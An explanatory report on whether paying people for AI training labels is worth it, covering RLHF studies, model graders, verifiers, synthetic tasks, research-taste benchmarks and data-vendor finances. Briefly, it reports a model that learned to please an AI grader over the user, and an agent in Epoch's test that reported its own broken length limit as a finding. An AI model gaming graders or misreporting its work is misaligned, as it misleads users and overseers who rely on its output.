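Paying people for labels makes sense only if the labels improve a model enough to justify their price and no other model could supply them for less. Developers have tested both conditions since 2022. Their early experiments showed large gains from modest amounts of human work, and in later ones they used models to do much of that work.

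### What the first labels achieved

OpenAI used very little labour by today's standards to make InstructGPT, the 2022 model that set the pattern for post-training. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a team of about 40 contractors, whom OpenAI found through Scale AI and the freelance site Upwork. They wrote demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts and ranked four to nine model answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. Ranking four answers gives 6 pairwise comparisons and ranking nine gives 36, so the contractors produced roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million comparisons.

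People preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of GPT-3, the same model without this training, 85% of the time. The figure was 71% when GPT-3 got a carefully written prompt with examples. People even preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only facts from the prompt, 21% of InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information, compared with 41% of GPT-3's.

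OpenAI also tested whether free data worked as well. It trained GPT-3 on two public collections of language tasks, using about a million examples from each. People preferred InstructGPT, which was trained on a much smaller set of examples, to the resulting models 78% and 79% of the time. InstructGPT did better because its examples matched what OpenAI's customers asked for. The public collections consisted largely of tasks that are easy to score, such as sorting texts into categories, which made up only about 18% of customers' requests. More than half of the requests were for open-ended writing and brainstorming.

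These results measure what people liked, so they don't show that the small model had more knowledge than the large one. The contractors who judged the answers had also produced the training data, and might have preferred answers that matched their own tastes. OpenAI checked this with a second group of contractors, who preferred InstructGPT about as often. The comparison also favours labels, because GPT-3 had no post-training and the first labels a model gets probably help it most.

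*LIMA*, a 2023 paper by Zhou and colleagues, mostly at Meta, used even fewer. The team fine-tuned a model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 prompts and answers, with no preference data. They selected 750 of the examples from forums and other websites and wrote or adapted the rest. People rated the model's answers at least as good as GPT-4's on 43% of 300 test prompts. When the team trained a smaller model on forum answers, 32,000 examples worked no better than 2,000. They concluded that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge in pre-training and needs demonstrations mainly to learn the style of a good reply.

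That conclusion fits ordinary chatbot questions better than professional work. GPT-4 still won 57% of the comparisons, and 6 of the 50 LIMA answers the team examined closely failed to do what the prompt required. Choosing the 1,000 examples also took a lot of effort, so their number understates the labour. *s1* (Muennighoff and colleagues, 2025) later found something similar for mathematical reasoning. Training on 1,000 carefully chosen problems, with worked solutions from a Google model, worked about as well as training on all 59,000 the team had collected.

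For *Llama 2*, Meta stopped buying demonstrations after 27,540, because the model's own answers were often as good as the ones annotators wrote, and moved the money to comparisons. It collected more than 1.4 million of them, and the accuracy of its reward models was still rising with more data. Meta explained that annotators vary in how well they write, and a model that imitates them learns from the weak answers too. Annotators agree more readily on which of two answers is worse, so training on comparisons can make a model write better than most annotators could.

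In Meta's test on about 4,000 prompts, people preferred the largest Llama 2 chat model to ChatGPT on 36% of prompts and called a tie on 31.5%. The prompts included no coding or reasoning, and the result does not separate the effect of the comparisons from that of everything else Meta did. Still, *LIMA* and *Llama 2* conflict less than they seem to, because demonstrations of ordinary chat stop helping a model early, while human judgments of its latest answers keep helping for much longer.

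### Gains from expert tasks and rubrics

More recent studies start from models that have already had plenty of post-training, and the gains are smaller. Surge AI's *EnterpriseBench CoreCraft* (2026) trained GLM-4.6, an open model from Z.ai, in a simulated customer-support department. Experts wrote the rubric for each task, and the model passed only if it met every criterion. One round of training raised its pass rate on new tasks from 25.4% to 36.8%. The model also improved on three outside benchmarks, by 4.5% to 7.4%.

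Surge wrote both the training tasks and the first test, so a model could improve on that test just by getting used to Surge's simulated office. The gains on outside benchmarks matter most because they suggest that the model learned something more general. But Surge sells RL environments, so it had a financial reason to publish a success.

In *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal et al., 2025), Scale AI, another vendor, compared two ways of training a small model on medical questions. In one, a grading model gave each answer a single overall score. In the other, it graded each answer against a rubric. The model trained with rubrics scored up to about 30% higher on HealthBench, a test for which OpenAI had 262 physicians write more than 48,000 grading criteria.

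This is good evidence for rubrics but weaker evidence for paying experts to write them, because a model wrote the rubrics that Scale trained on. The model worked from reference answers, and rubrics written without them did worse. The study suggests that a developer may need an expert's answer to each question but could have a model write the criteria.

A study from outside the vendor industry points the same way. Researchers at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, reported in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (Huang and colleagues, 2025) that about 5,000 training examples improved an open model by 5.2% on open-ended tasks such as writing. They had more than 10,000 rubrics, written by people, by models or by both together. Their headline result does not show how much the human-written rubrics contributed.

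None of these studies compares buying expert data with spending the same money on something else. A developer choosing between $1 million of rubrics and $1 million of chips would want to train one model each way and test both. The largest developers have probably done this, but they have little reason to publish the results.

### Models that grade under written principles

A model can replace a human grader if its verdicts match a person's closely enough. In 2022, OpenAI's reward models predicted a contractor's choices almost as well as a second contractor would have. Ouyang and colleagues reported that two contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, while a reward model predicted the choices of the contractors it had learned from with 72.4% accuracy and those of other contractors with 69.6% accuracy. The reward model still had to be trained on human comparisons first.

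Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (Bai et al., 2022) removed the need for many of the human comparisons. In the first stage, a model answers a prompt that invites a harmful reply, such as a request for help getting into a neighbour's wifi. The model then uses one of 16 written principles, chosen at random, to criticise its answer, and rewrites it. After several rounds, Anthropic fine-tunes the model on the rewritten answers.

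In the second stage, a grading model replaces the human judge. It reads a prompt, two answers and a principle, and picks an answer. Suppose a developer applied the method to contract reviews, with the principle "Choose the answer that gives the customer better warning of costly terms." The grading model might give a probability of 0.6 to the reply "A" and 0.2 to the reply "B", with the rest going to other words. Dividing each by their sum of 0.8 gives 75% for A and 25% for B.

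The reward model then learns to predict 75%. In the earlier contract example it predicted 82% for answer A, so training would lower its prediction a little, whereas a lawyer's plain verdict for A would have raised it. The percentages convey the grading model's uncertainty, which a single human verdict cannot do.

Anthropic's researchers still wrote the principles, and people wrote tens of thousands of the prompts. Anthropic also kept using human comparisons to teach the model to be helpful, and paid crowdworkers to judge the finished models. The method saved labour on one task, judging harm, which many annotators find unpleasant.

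Google then made a more direct comparison in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee and colleagues, 2023), training one summarising model on human preferences and another on a model's preferences. People preferred the first to an ordinary fine-tuned model 73% of the time and the second 71% of the time, and had no preference between the two. Google estimated that the model's labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. However, most people who have read a post can easily tell whether a short summary of it is fair.

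Rubrics extend the method to harder subjects because the expert supplies the standard and the model only applies it. Suppose a developer pays a lawyer $100 an hour for ten hours to write a rubric, then uses it to grade 10,000 answers. A lawyer spending ten minutes on each answer would take 1,667 hours and cost about $167,000. A model would cost $500, assuming five cents per grade.

The developer should still check some of the grades. If a lawyer regraded 400 of the answers and found 5% of the model's grades wrong, the true rate would probably be between 3% and 7%. That check takes 67 hours and costs about $6,700, which brings the total to about $8,200 instead of $168,000. A developer that skips the check saves most of that $8,200, but may not find out that its grader is wrong until after training.

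In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (2026), Dev, Paskov and colleagues compared five ways of setting up model graders at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. They recommend using model graders to replace or supplement non-specialist human graders in large evaluations, because the models cost less and are about as accurate. For small grading models or long rubrics, they suggest checking one criterion at a time, but only after testing this against giving the model the whole rubric at once.

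University of Cambridge researchers (2026) were less favourable, finding AI alone far too shallow and inconsistent to grade undergraduate essays. They want a person to decide every final mark, but see a use for AI as a second opinion, since a large gap between its mark and the examiner's can show that an essay needs another look. The two findings are compatible because random mistakes largely cancel out over 10,000 training answers, but not in a single student's mark.

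Mistakes that all lean the same way do not cancel out, and RL makes them worse. If a grader gives too much credit for a confident tone, the model will use that tone more with every round of training. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, thinks something like this has happened to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a model that is very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, even when the user wanted something else. This is one user's impression, backed by mostly negative feedback from others, and OpenAI's training may not be the cause. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged at the launch that the company had more work to do to make its models pleasant to work with.

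### Answers that a program can check

A verifier avoids the problem of a biased judge when a task has a definite answer. DeepSeek used verifiers on mathematics and programming problems to train R1-Zero, which learned to reason without human demonstrations. It rewarded each attempt for a correct result and for setting out the reasoning in the required format, weighting the two equally. DeepSeek avoided a learned reward model at this stage because it expected the language model to find ways to exploit one.

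According to DeepSeek's January 2025 paper, R1-Zero's score on a difficult American school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71%. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched languages mid-argument.

DeepSeek brought back some of the usual human work to make R1, the model it released. It began with a few thousand readable examples of long reasoning, some of which were R1-Zero outputs that people had edited. Later it fine-tuned the model on about 600,000 reasoning examples and 200,000 others, such as writing and factual questions, and used reward models for requests that no program could check. The model itself generated almost all the reasoning examples, and DeepSeek discarded those with wrong answers before using the rest.

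Mathematics was also the easy case, because people had already written problems and answers for students. In most professional work, someone has to invent the task and write a verifier that accepts every correct solution and rejects the rest. OpenAI's audit of programming tasks found that verifiers often fail to do this. RL with verifiers therefore shifts human work from writing answers to writing tests. This can save a lot of work, since one test can mark millions of attempts.

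Someone also has to decide what to test. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, a post on the forum LessWrong, frmsaul (2026) argues that AI safety researchers should turn as much of their work as possible into tasks with a score that anyone can check, and give those tasks to models. frmsaul accepts that people would still have to decide which scores are worth raising, and adds that some questions are hard to express as a score, such as whether a safety technique will keep working on more capable models.

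### Tasks that models write

Models can write the tasks too. An early method, *Self-Instruct* (Wang and colleagues, 2022), started with 175 tasks written by people. The program gave GPT-3 eight tasks at a time, prompted it to write new ones, and discarded any too similar to existing ones. This produced about 52,000 instructions. When one of the researchers checked 200 of them, 92% described a sensible task, but only 54% came with both a suitable input and a correct answer. Models have improved a great deal since then, but the check shows why a developer can't judge synthetic data by the instructions alone.

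Software tests can do part of the checking. *SWE-smith* (Yang and colleagues, 2025) planted bugs in 128 public projects, often by asking a model to rewrite working code. It kept only bugs that made at least one previously passing test fail. This produced 50,000 tasks with ready-made verifiers. A model trained on solutions to some of them solved 40.2% of SWE-bench Verified, the public set of programming tasks described earlier. The approach relies on tests that programmers had already written for their own purposes, so it works only where such tests exist.

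*Absolute Zero* (Zhao and colleagues, 2025) went further and did without a starting collection of tasks. One model both invents short programming puzzles and solves them, while a computer runs the code to find the right answers. The model earns a reward for each puzzle it invents:

reward = 1 − average success rate, or 0 if every attempt fails or every attempt passes

If the model solves a puzzle in two of eight attempts, the average is 0.25 and the reward is 0.75. This automates the search for the right difficulty, which vendors otherwise do by hand. But it works because a computer can run any puzzle and determine the answer, which it can't do for a negotiation over a liability clause.

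| Substitute | Human work it removes | Human work that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Grading by a model | Judging each answer | Writing the principles or supplying expert answers, and checking a sample of grades |
| RL with a verifier | Writing demonstrations and judging attempts | Choosing tasks, and writing and repairing the verifier |
| Tasks written by models | Writing most of the tasks | Supplying starting tasks or working software, and checking that the new tasks are sound |

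The first two rows apply only when someone can state the standard in advance. Experts often make choices they find hard to reduce to rules, such as which of two research projects is worth a year of someone's time.

### TASTE and the judgement of research

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models could predict which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers preferred. They built the benchmark through Anthropic's fellowship programme. The best model they tested, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' choice 60% of the time, and they estimate that another researcher would match it 77% of the time.

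Getting reliable human verdicts was difficult. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and four researchers independently scored each group on a scale of one to five. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Estimated agreement was 53% before the discussion. Discussion raised it to 68% for verdicts the researchers were strongly confident about, and keeping only proposals scored at least two points apart raised it to 77%. Some early disagreements were about how well a technique would work, but others arose because someone had misread the proposal.

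One expert's quick opinion on such a question is therefore close to worthless as a label. A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* worked out that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal. Four researchers would need a total of 40 minutes, which costs $67 at $100 an hour and $267 at $400. The reader thought neither the researchers nor the models spent enough time or effort to form a considered view, since the models wrote little before answering and could not search the web. The models also had no discussion stage.

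Both percentages are uncertain. With 92 pairs, guessing would score 50% on average with a standard error of 5.2 points, so 60% is about two standard errors above chance. Almost all the other models scored closer to 50%. The human figure comes from taking a different researcher's score for each proposal and seeing which was higher. A more common method, which uses only pairs where another researcher scored both proposals, gives 83% but covers just 50 of the 92 pairs.

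Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If those 74 are among the 92, it chose correctly on 51 of them and on only 4 of the other 18, where both proposals answered the same question. Someone guessing would do that badly less than 2% of the time. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that one cause is models paying too much attention to how closely a proposal answers the question. A developer might be able to correct that with better instructions or training, and they expect future models could close the gap.

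General ability does not seem to be enough for this kind of judgement. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance on TASTE, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. The test is small, so bad luck may explain part of their low scores, but they are no evidence that such judgement improves automatically as models get better at other work.

A deeper limitation of TASTE is that nobody carried out the proposed research. A model that was better than the researchers at spotting successful projects would lose points whenever the researchers were wrong. *IdeaTaste* (2026) instead gave six models the research literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what people in the same four fields published in 2026. The models chose the right topics but seldom proposed the specific approaches that researchers went on to use.

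Experts then compared some of those proposals with the real 2026 papers without knowing which were which. The AI proposals were weakest on their chances of success and came closest to the papers on presentation. Ideas that no human paper shared did worst, so the models were probably not finding good projects that people had missed. A grader that gives too much weight to presentation would overrate such proposals.

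### Work that models can do and work they can judge

Models seem to be better at designing research than at choosing what to research. According to analyses that Hall and Myers (2026) cite in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, AI's ability to direct its own research has doubled every three months since December 2025 and now exceeds a baseline set by human experts. When Hall and Myers themselves compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist, the newest models designed better studies than the scholar had, but mostly failed to choose better questions.

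In fields with checkable answers, models already match or exceed skilled people. They solve open problems in mathematics, and GPT-6 Astra set a record on Epoch AI's index of mathematical ability, according to Lee in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the same model equalled people at ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules players have to discover, and needed no more moves than they did. Developers have little reason to pay people to demonstrate tasks like these, though they may still pay them to find harder ones.

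Skill at such tasks is a poor guide to judgement. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) introduced TASTE-BENCH, an unrelated benchmark with a similar name, in which models choose between two ways of continuing a long task. Of 11 models, GPT-5.5 ranked eighth on SWE-bench Verified but second on TASTE-BENCH, while DeepSeek V4 Flash ranked fifth and tenth respectively. Models that scored higher on one benchmark tended to score higher on the other, but with so few models the correlation could be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.89.

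Ordinary office work mixes both kinds of task. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models real work from their organisation, Epoch AI, and graded the results by the standards they apply to colleagues. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. They did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that needed judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a length limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then reported those failures as a major finding about the models it was testing.

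A month later Epoch AI repeated the exercise with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models, including the two that rank highest on Epoch AI's general index of ability, met the standard for an employee. A model used as a grader might also favour answers that resemble its own. If so, RL would reward the resemblance, and a second copy of the same model might not detect the bias. Comparing a sample of the grader's verdicts with an expert's could reveal it.

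Even so, AI agents have improved quickly at paid work. The Remote Labor Index tests them on real freelance projects, in fields such as architecture and video, and people compare the results with a paid professional's. When it came out, the best agent matched the professional on 2.5% of projects. By July 2026 Claude Fable 5 did so on 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. People still judged every project.

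Models already do some tasks that people used to do. Hong and colleagues removed basic chart-making from their test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its daily work. Its designers still make more complicated graphics. When Fable 5.1 was given many examples of the house style, it produced a chart so crowded that it was hard to read.

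## The companies that supply labelled data

Much of the human work that models cannot yet replace comes from data vendors, which recruit people and sell what they produce to developers. One vendor, Mercor, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026 and paid about two thirds of it to its contractors. Investors valued the company at $20 billion in November.

### From image tags to simulated offices

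Early vendors of labelled data mostly hired contractors in poorer countries for fairly simple jobs, according to TechCrunch's *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won't share*. Chirag Mahapatra, a vice-president at Mercor, told 硅星人Pro that people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, used to sort spam and mark stop signs in photographs for self-driving cars. Scale AI, founded in 2016, used a platform called Remotasks for images and later built another, Outlier, for language models.

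Cheap labelling worked badly when the labels depended on knowing a culture. In 2022 Surge AI relabelled a Google dataset of Reddit posts that workers in India had labelled by emotion. Contrary Research reports that Surge found 30% of the labels severely wrong. The workers had labelled excited swearing as anger and a sarcastic remark about cold fast food as love. Surge sells a more expensive alternative, so it had a reason to look for errors, but anyone can check these examples. Surge's founder, Edwin Chen, had received poor data at Google, Twitter and Facebook, and dismissed the older vendors as "body shops" in *Feeding the machine*.

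Chatbot developers then began to buy comparisons of answers, and as their chatbots improved, they also began to buy work from experts. Mahapatra described recruiting people with doctorates from MIT and Harvard, and medallists from mathematics olympiads, to write solutions and set grading criteria. Mercor had expected developers to want such people, and was more surprised by how quickly the experts agreed to do the work, often to pay tuition fees or earn extra income.

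The newest product is the RL environment. By January 2026 SemiAnalysis had counted more than 35 companies selling environments, nearly all with fewer than 20 employees and no more than three customers. Older vendors have started selling them too, by hiring programmers or buying start-ups. But environments are software, and a company that is good at managing annotators isn't necessarily good at building software.

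### How a vendor fills an order

Suppose a developer's model keeps missing renewal clauses in supplier contracts, and the developer orders 2,000 tasks to correct this. Its researchers first write a specification covering the kinds of contract, the mistakes to target, the difficulty and the file format. SemiAnalysis believes Anthropic makes its vendors use particular software for most simulated environments, because Anthropic buys from more than a dozen companies and needs their products to work together.

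The vendor sets a price based on what such experts normally earn and how long the work will take, then adds the cost of building the environment and checking for mistakes. Speed matters at this stage because developers' needs can change every month. Huxiu reports that a Chinese vendor with a friend in a developer's purchasing department may hear of an order two weeks before its rivals. It can use that time to find experts and send samples.

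Next the vendor has to find the experts, such as lawyers. Most of the companies that supply experts began as recruiters, so they already had ways to find and test people. Sacra's *Surge AI* describes a system in which a customer can ask for, say, native Spanish speakers who know accounting, and a program sends the work to people who match. Applicants must first pass a background check and tests in their subject. For other jobs, a test is not enough. Mahapatra said that being good at Python no longer qualifies a programmer, because Mercor also needs to see how that person connects a customer database to other business software.

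The lawyers usually sign on for at least three months, part-time or full-time. They invent the tasks, write the expected answers and decide how to score them. People in the trade told 硅星人Pro that a rubric for a complicated task can have 40 or 50 criteria, and occasionally more than 100. The price rises with the number of criteria.

Reviewers check the work while it is under way. Surge mixes in questions whose answers it knows, compares workers who labelled the same item, and keeps a trust rating for each worker. If a label looks poor, the system sends the item to someone else.

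Raw agreement between two people can be misleading, so a common measure, Cohen's kappa, subtracts the agreement that luck would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two lawyers each pass 80% of a batch of answers, they would agree 68% of the time by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If they actually agree 85% of the time, their kappa is (0.85 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.53. This is only about half of the agreement possible beyond chance, which suggests that the rubric is unclear or that one of them is careless.

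The developer inspects a sample on delivery, but this check can fail. Huxiu reports one such case, in which a leading developer in Beijing ordered 100,000 questions and answers in law, medicine and programming for 5 million yuan (about $740,000). The main contractor hired a subcontractor, which hired student agents, and each kept a share.

| Who received the work | Price per item |
|---|---|
| Main contractor | 50 yuan |
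| Regional subcontractor | 30 yuan |
| Campus agents and organisers of chat groups | 12 to 15 yuan |
| Students who did the work | 1.5 to 3 yuan |

The students received 3% to 6% of what the developer paid. At 3 yuan (44 cents) an answer, the pay was too low for careful legal writing, so scripts produced most of the data. Buyers usually check 3% to 5% of a delivery, so the subcontractors took care over the first 5%. This trick works only if the buyer checks the beginning of the file, because if only 5% of the items were good, a random sample of 50 would contain about 47 bad ones.

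Even carefully made data may not improve a model, so a developer also tests its effect in training. In an ablation test, the developer trains two copies of a model identically, except that only one gets the vendor's data, and then compares them on tasks that were not in their training data. Large Chinese developers now test each supplier's data this way and permanently drop suppliers whose data does not help.

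Mercor has published a result of this kind, according to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026). Its specialists prepared 1,928 tasks to train one of Alibaba's open Qwen models. The model's success rate on 480 separate tasks rose from 16.11% to 27.29%. At $200 to $2,000 a task, the usual range in Barber and Denain's interviews, the training tasks would have cost between $390,000 and $3.9 million, or $34,000 to $345,000 for each percentage point gained. Mercor ran the test itself and had an incentive to publish a good result.

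A gain of 11 points is too large to be luck, since the standard error of the difference is about 2.6 points if the two scores are treated as independent. A gain of 2 points on the same test would be weak evidence of improvement. Many orders are small parts of a large training mixture, so their effects may be too small to measure this way. This may help explain a complaint in Huxiu that one developer praises a batch of data and another finds it useless. The two developers' models may also have different weaknesses.

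Even after a successful order, the next one is not easy to fill, because developers won't buy the same material again. They can rework 100,000 purchased items into 300,000, so a vendor that has covered one branch of law has to move on to another.

### What goes into an RL environment

The simplest environment is a copy of a website. A vendor hires programmers, often overseas, to reproduce the screens and buttons of a food-delivery service such as DoorDash, so that the model can practise ordering dinner without placing real orders. More elaborate environments connect copies of email, chat, file storage and office software, so that a message in one can change the work in another. For example, a simulated manager might write halfway through a contract review that the supplier has offered a new price.

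SemiAnalysis describes how one company, HUD, turns existing software into an environment. HUD puts the software in a container, an isolated package that can be copied and run thousands of times at once. A second program gives the model a list of actions, such as clicking at a certain point or typing some text. It carries out the action the model chooses and returns the new screen. Each task adds an instruction, a starting state and a test of success.

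The test should check what changed in the software, because a "sent" message can appear even when the email went to the wrong person or lacked its attachment. Scale AI's *RL Environments* advertises verifiers that look for such changes instead of accepting plausible text, along with a record of every action so that a developer can find where an attempt went wrong. The system also has to handle many attempts at once. Environments often crashed under that load in 2025, according to 硅星人Pro, though this had become much less common by late 2026.

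Programming environments are in the greatest demand, and developers can make some of them almost automatically. SWE-rebench, a research project, began with 450,000 proposed code changes from 30,000 public projects. It kept changes that had a clear description, affected more than one file and came with tests. A language model worked out how to install each project, and software ran the same kind of before-and-after check that SWE-bench uses. This left 21,336 tasks, just under 5% of the original changes.

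DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from public projects to train its V3.2 model. At $200 to $2,000 each, buying that many would have cost $4.9 million to $49 million. Private code is valuable because rivals can mine the same public code and models may have seen the solutions. SemiAnalysis believes that buyers have acquired failed start-ups just to turn their code into environments. Mercor has advertised for founders and chief technology officers who can let it use a company's working code, and told TechCrunch that a few had accepted.

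A cloned website costs about $20,000, as much as a single rare software-engineering task. The developer pays once and can reuse the site to train later models. If its researchers write 200 tasks for the site, the site adds about $100 to the cost of each.

The price of an ordinary expert task can be estimated from the expert's hours and hourly pay. If a lawyer spends ten hours at $100 an hour, and contractors receive two thirds of the price, as at Mercor, the developer pays $1,500. At $400 an hour, it pays $6,000. The first price is within the usual range of $200 to $2,000, while the second is three times the top of that range and closer to the $5,000 or more that leading developers pay for a decent coding task, according to Kan and colleagues. Neither price includes the cost of a programmer's time to build a verifier.

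Vendors defend high prices by pointing to the computing that a faulty task wastes. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* estimates computing costs from the $15 per million output tokens that xAI charged customers for Grok 4. An attempt at an advanced task produced around 100,000 tokens, which would cost $1.50. Attempts were getting about five times longer each year, so one might cost $7.50 a year later. At that price, the $2,400 of computing that Mechanize expects a developer to spend on a task would pay for 320 attempts.

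The argument is sound but limited, because it uses the retail price of computing. A developer training on its own chips pays only their running costs, though it also loses revenue if it could have sold the same capacity to customers. A high price does not guarantee a good task, so the developer still has to test the tasks it buys.

### The main suppliers

Scale AI was the largest vendor for years, with customers as varied as General Motors and the US government. It still sells data, evaluations and environments, but it lost most of its work for leading developers after Meta bought 49% of it in June 2025.

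Palazzolo and Weinberg reported in *The Little-Known Startup That Has Surged Past Scale AI* that Surge AI had already overtaken Scale AI in revenue. Surge sells comparisons, rubrics, finished datasets and environments, and charges 1.5 to 10 times as much as its competitors. It pitches to a developer's researchers, who may care more about quality than purchasing managers do. One unplanned two-hour call with a researcher at Google led to a contract worth more than $100 million a year.

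Surge recruits through a subsidiary, Data Annotation, whose website never mentions Surge. Contrary Research estimates Surge's workforce at more than a million people in 50 countries, while Sacra estimates it at about 50,000 contractors. The estimates may differ because the first includes everyone who has registered and the second includes only those who work regularly.

Mercor began in 2023 with software that interviewed job applicants, and it now claims a network of more than five million experts. It was supplying engineers to Scale by early 2024, although Contrary Research dates its move into AI training to the Meta deal of 2025. The Information reported that Mercor was also supplying experts to OpenAI by the time its annualised revenue reached $100 million. In July 2026 it bought Deeptune, whose team had spent two years copying hundreds of business applications for use in training models.

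Handshake was a recruiting site for American students before it began supplying labelled data in 2025. Its 18 million students and graduates give it an unusually large pool of people with recent specialised training. According to Huxiu, it also employs about 800 experts full-time, which makes it less dependent on freelancers than most of its competitors.

Turing used to find jobs for software engineers. OpenAI hired it in 2022 to help train a coding model, and Turing made such work its main business. It draws on more than three million developers worldwide and sells cloned websites as well as coding data. micro1, a younger company, recruits experts as Mercor does. Its annualised revenue grew from $100 million to $500 million in eight months, although it had raised only $41.6 million from investors. This suggests that newcomers can enter the business fairly cheaply.

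Snorkel AI grew out of Stanford research on programs that label data by rule, such as marking every email that contains a certain phrase as spam. It later added work by experts. Two older companies, Appen in Australia and Innodata in the United States, are publicly listed and publish regular accounts. *The Data Labeling Company Serving Chinese Model Builders* (Palazzolo) covers Appen's efforts to win business from Chinese developers.

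Most vendors are private, so their figures come from leaks, investors and their own announcements. Annualised revenue is one month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so for a fast-growing company it is much higher than the past year's revenue.

| Company | Revenue | Money raised or sought | Valuation | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercor | $614 million, first half of 2026 | $750 million | $20 billion | Closed, November 2026 |
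| Snorkel AI | Not known | $350 million | $3.5 billion | Closed, September 2026 |
| Scale AI | $870 million, 2024 | $14.3 billion from Meta | $29 billion | Closed, June 2025 |
| micro1 | $500 million annualised, August 2026 | $35 million | $500 million | Closed, September 2025 |
| Turing | About $300 million annualised | $111 million | $2.2 billion | Closed, March 2025 |
| Handshake | $1 billion annualised, 2026 (AI business) | $200 million | $3.5 billion | Closed, January 2022 |
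| Surge AI | $1.2 billion, 2024 | Up to $1 billion | $15 billion to $30 billion | Talks, 2025 |
| UniPat | Not known | About $300 million | $2.5 billion | Talks, September 2026 |

Some of the valuations are out of date. Handshake's dates from three years before it started selling AI training data, and micro1's annualised revenue now equals its September 2025 valuation.

The amounts given for Surge show only what investors were willing to discuss. Sacra lists $1 billion of funding at the top of its profile, but the text below describes only negotiations, and Contrary Research says Surge has never taken outside money. Estimates of its recent revenue also differ. *Edwin Chen's Surge AI Helps Tech Giants Pursue AGI* (Moreau, 2026) puts it at $1.4 billion for 2025, whereas SemiAnalysis thought in January 2026 that it was closer to $1 billion a year.

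These figures give a rough check on estimates of the whole market. Mercor's annualised $2 billion, Surge's $1.4 billion, Handshake's $1 billion, micro1's $500 million and Turing's $300 million add up to $5.2 billion. This total leaves out Scale and many small companies, so Will Depue's estimate of about $7 billion a year for all vendors looks reasonable. The $10 billion that Dzieza and Field reported for 2025 looks high for vendors alone.

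Hovde (2025), in *Foreign influence risks in the AI data annotation sector*, estimated that each leading developer was spending roughly $1 billion a year on data annotation, which fits the lower total. This $1 billion is half of an equal share of the $10 billion, and no more than Anthropic had discussed spending on RL environments alone.

Turing's chief executive has given a higher estimate, that developers spend 10% to 20% as much on data as on computing, though Turing has an interest in making the market look large. At Anthropic's average rate of spending on computing from January to September 2026, this would be $2.5 billion to $5 billion a year. The upper figure is nearly the combined revenue of the five vendors above, which also supply OpenAI, Google and Meta.

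### What Mercor keeps

When a developer pays Mercor $1,500 for a lawyer's work, Mercor counts the full $1,500 as revenue and pays about $1,000 of it to the lawyer. According to 茄子's description of accounts that The Information obtained, Mercor had $614 million in revenue in the first half of 2026 and also paid about two thirds of it, $409 million, to contractors. That left roughly $205 million for its own staff, offices, software and profit.

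Mercor's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of the work, was about 27% in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026. It expects 46% in 2027 and 56% in 2030, but it made these forecasts while trying to attract investors.

The $614 million is probably 70% more than Mercor's revenue for the whole of 2025, not 70% more than a year earlier, as 茄子 describes it. Growth of 70% from a year earlier would put revenue in the first half of 2025 at $361 million, and Mercor cannot have earned that much so soon after reaching an annualised $100 million. If the comparison is with the whole of 2025, Mercor earned a gross profit of about $97 million that year and about twice as much in the next six months.

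Mercor's revenue also grew quickly within those six months. It averaged $102 million a month over the half-year, but June's annualised revenue of $2 billion equals about $167 million for that month. Mercor told investors it expected annualised revenue of $2.8 billion by the end of 2026.

Investors often value young companies at a multiple of revenue. Mercor's $20 billion valuation is 10 times its annualised revenue in June. A software company valued at 10 times revenue might keep 80 cents of each dollar after direct costs, which would put its valuation at 12.5 times gross profit. Mercor kept 33 cents, so its valuation is about 30 times gross profit. Gross revenue therefore makes Mercor's shares look much cheaper than they are. When Mercor was much smaller, The Information similarly warned that revenue at AI start-ups is not comparable to revenue at older business software companies.

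| Mercor valued at $20 billion | Annual gross profit | Valuation divided by gross profit |
|---|---|---|
| June 2026 revenue, 33% margin | $660 million | 30 |
| Forecast for end of 2026, 33% margin | $924 million | 22 |
| The same revenue, with the 46% margin forecast for 2027 | $1.29 billion | 16 |

Mercor may not receive all of the $750 million raised in the round. Foody (2026), in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, announced that the round included a sale of employees' shares, and the money for those shares goes to the employees. Mercor has not disclosed the amount, as Riley (2026) notes in *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation*. Investors valued the company at $20 billion, double the $10 billion of 13 months earlier.

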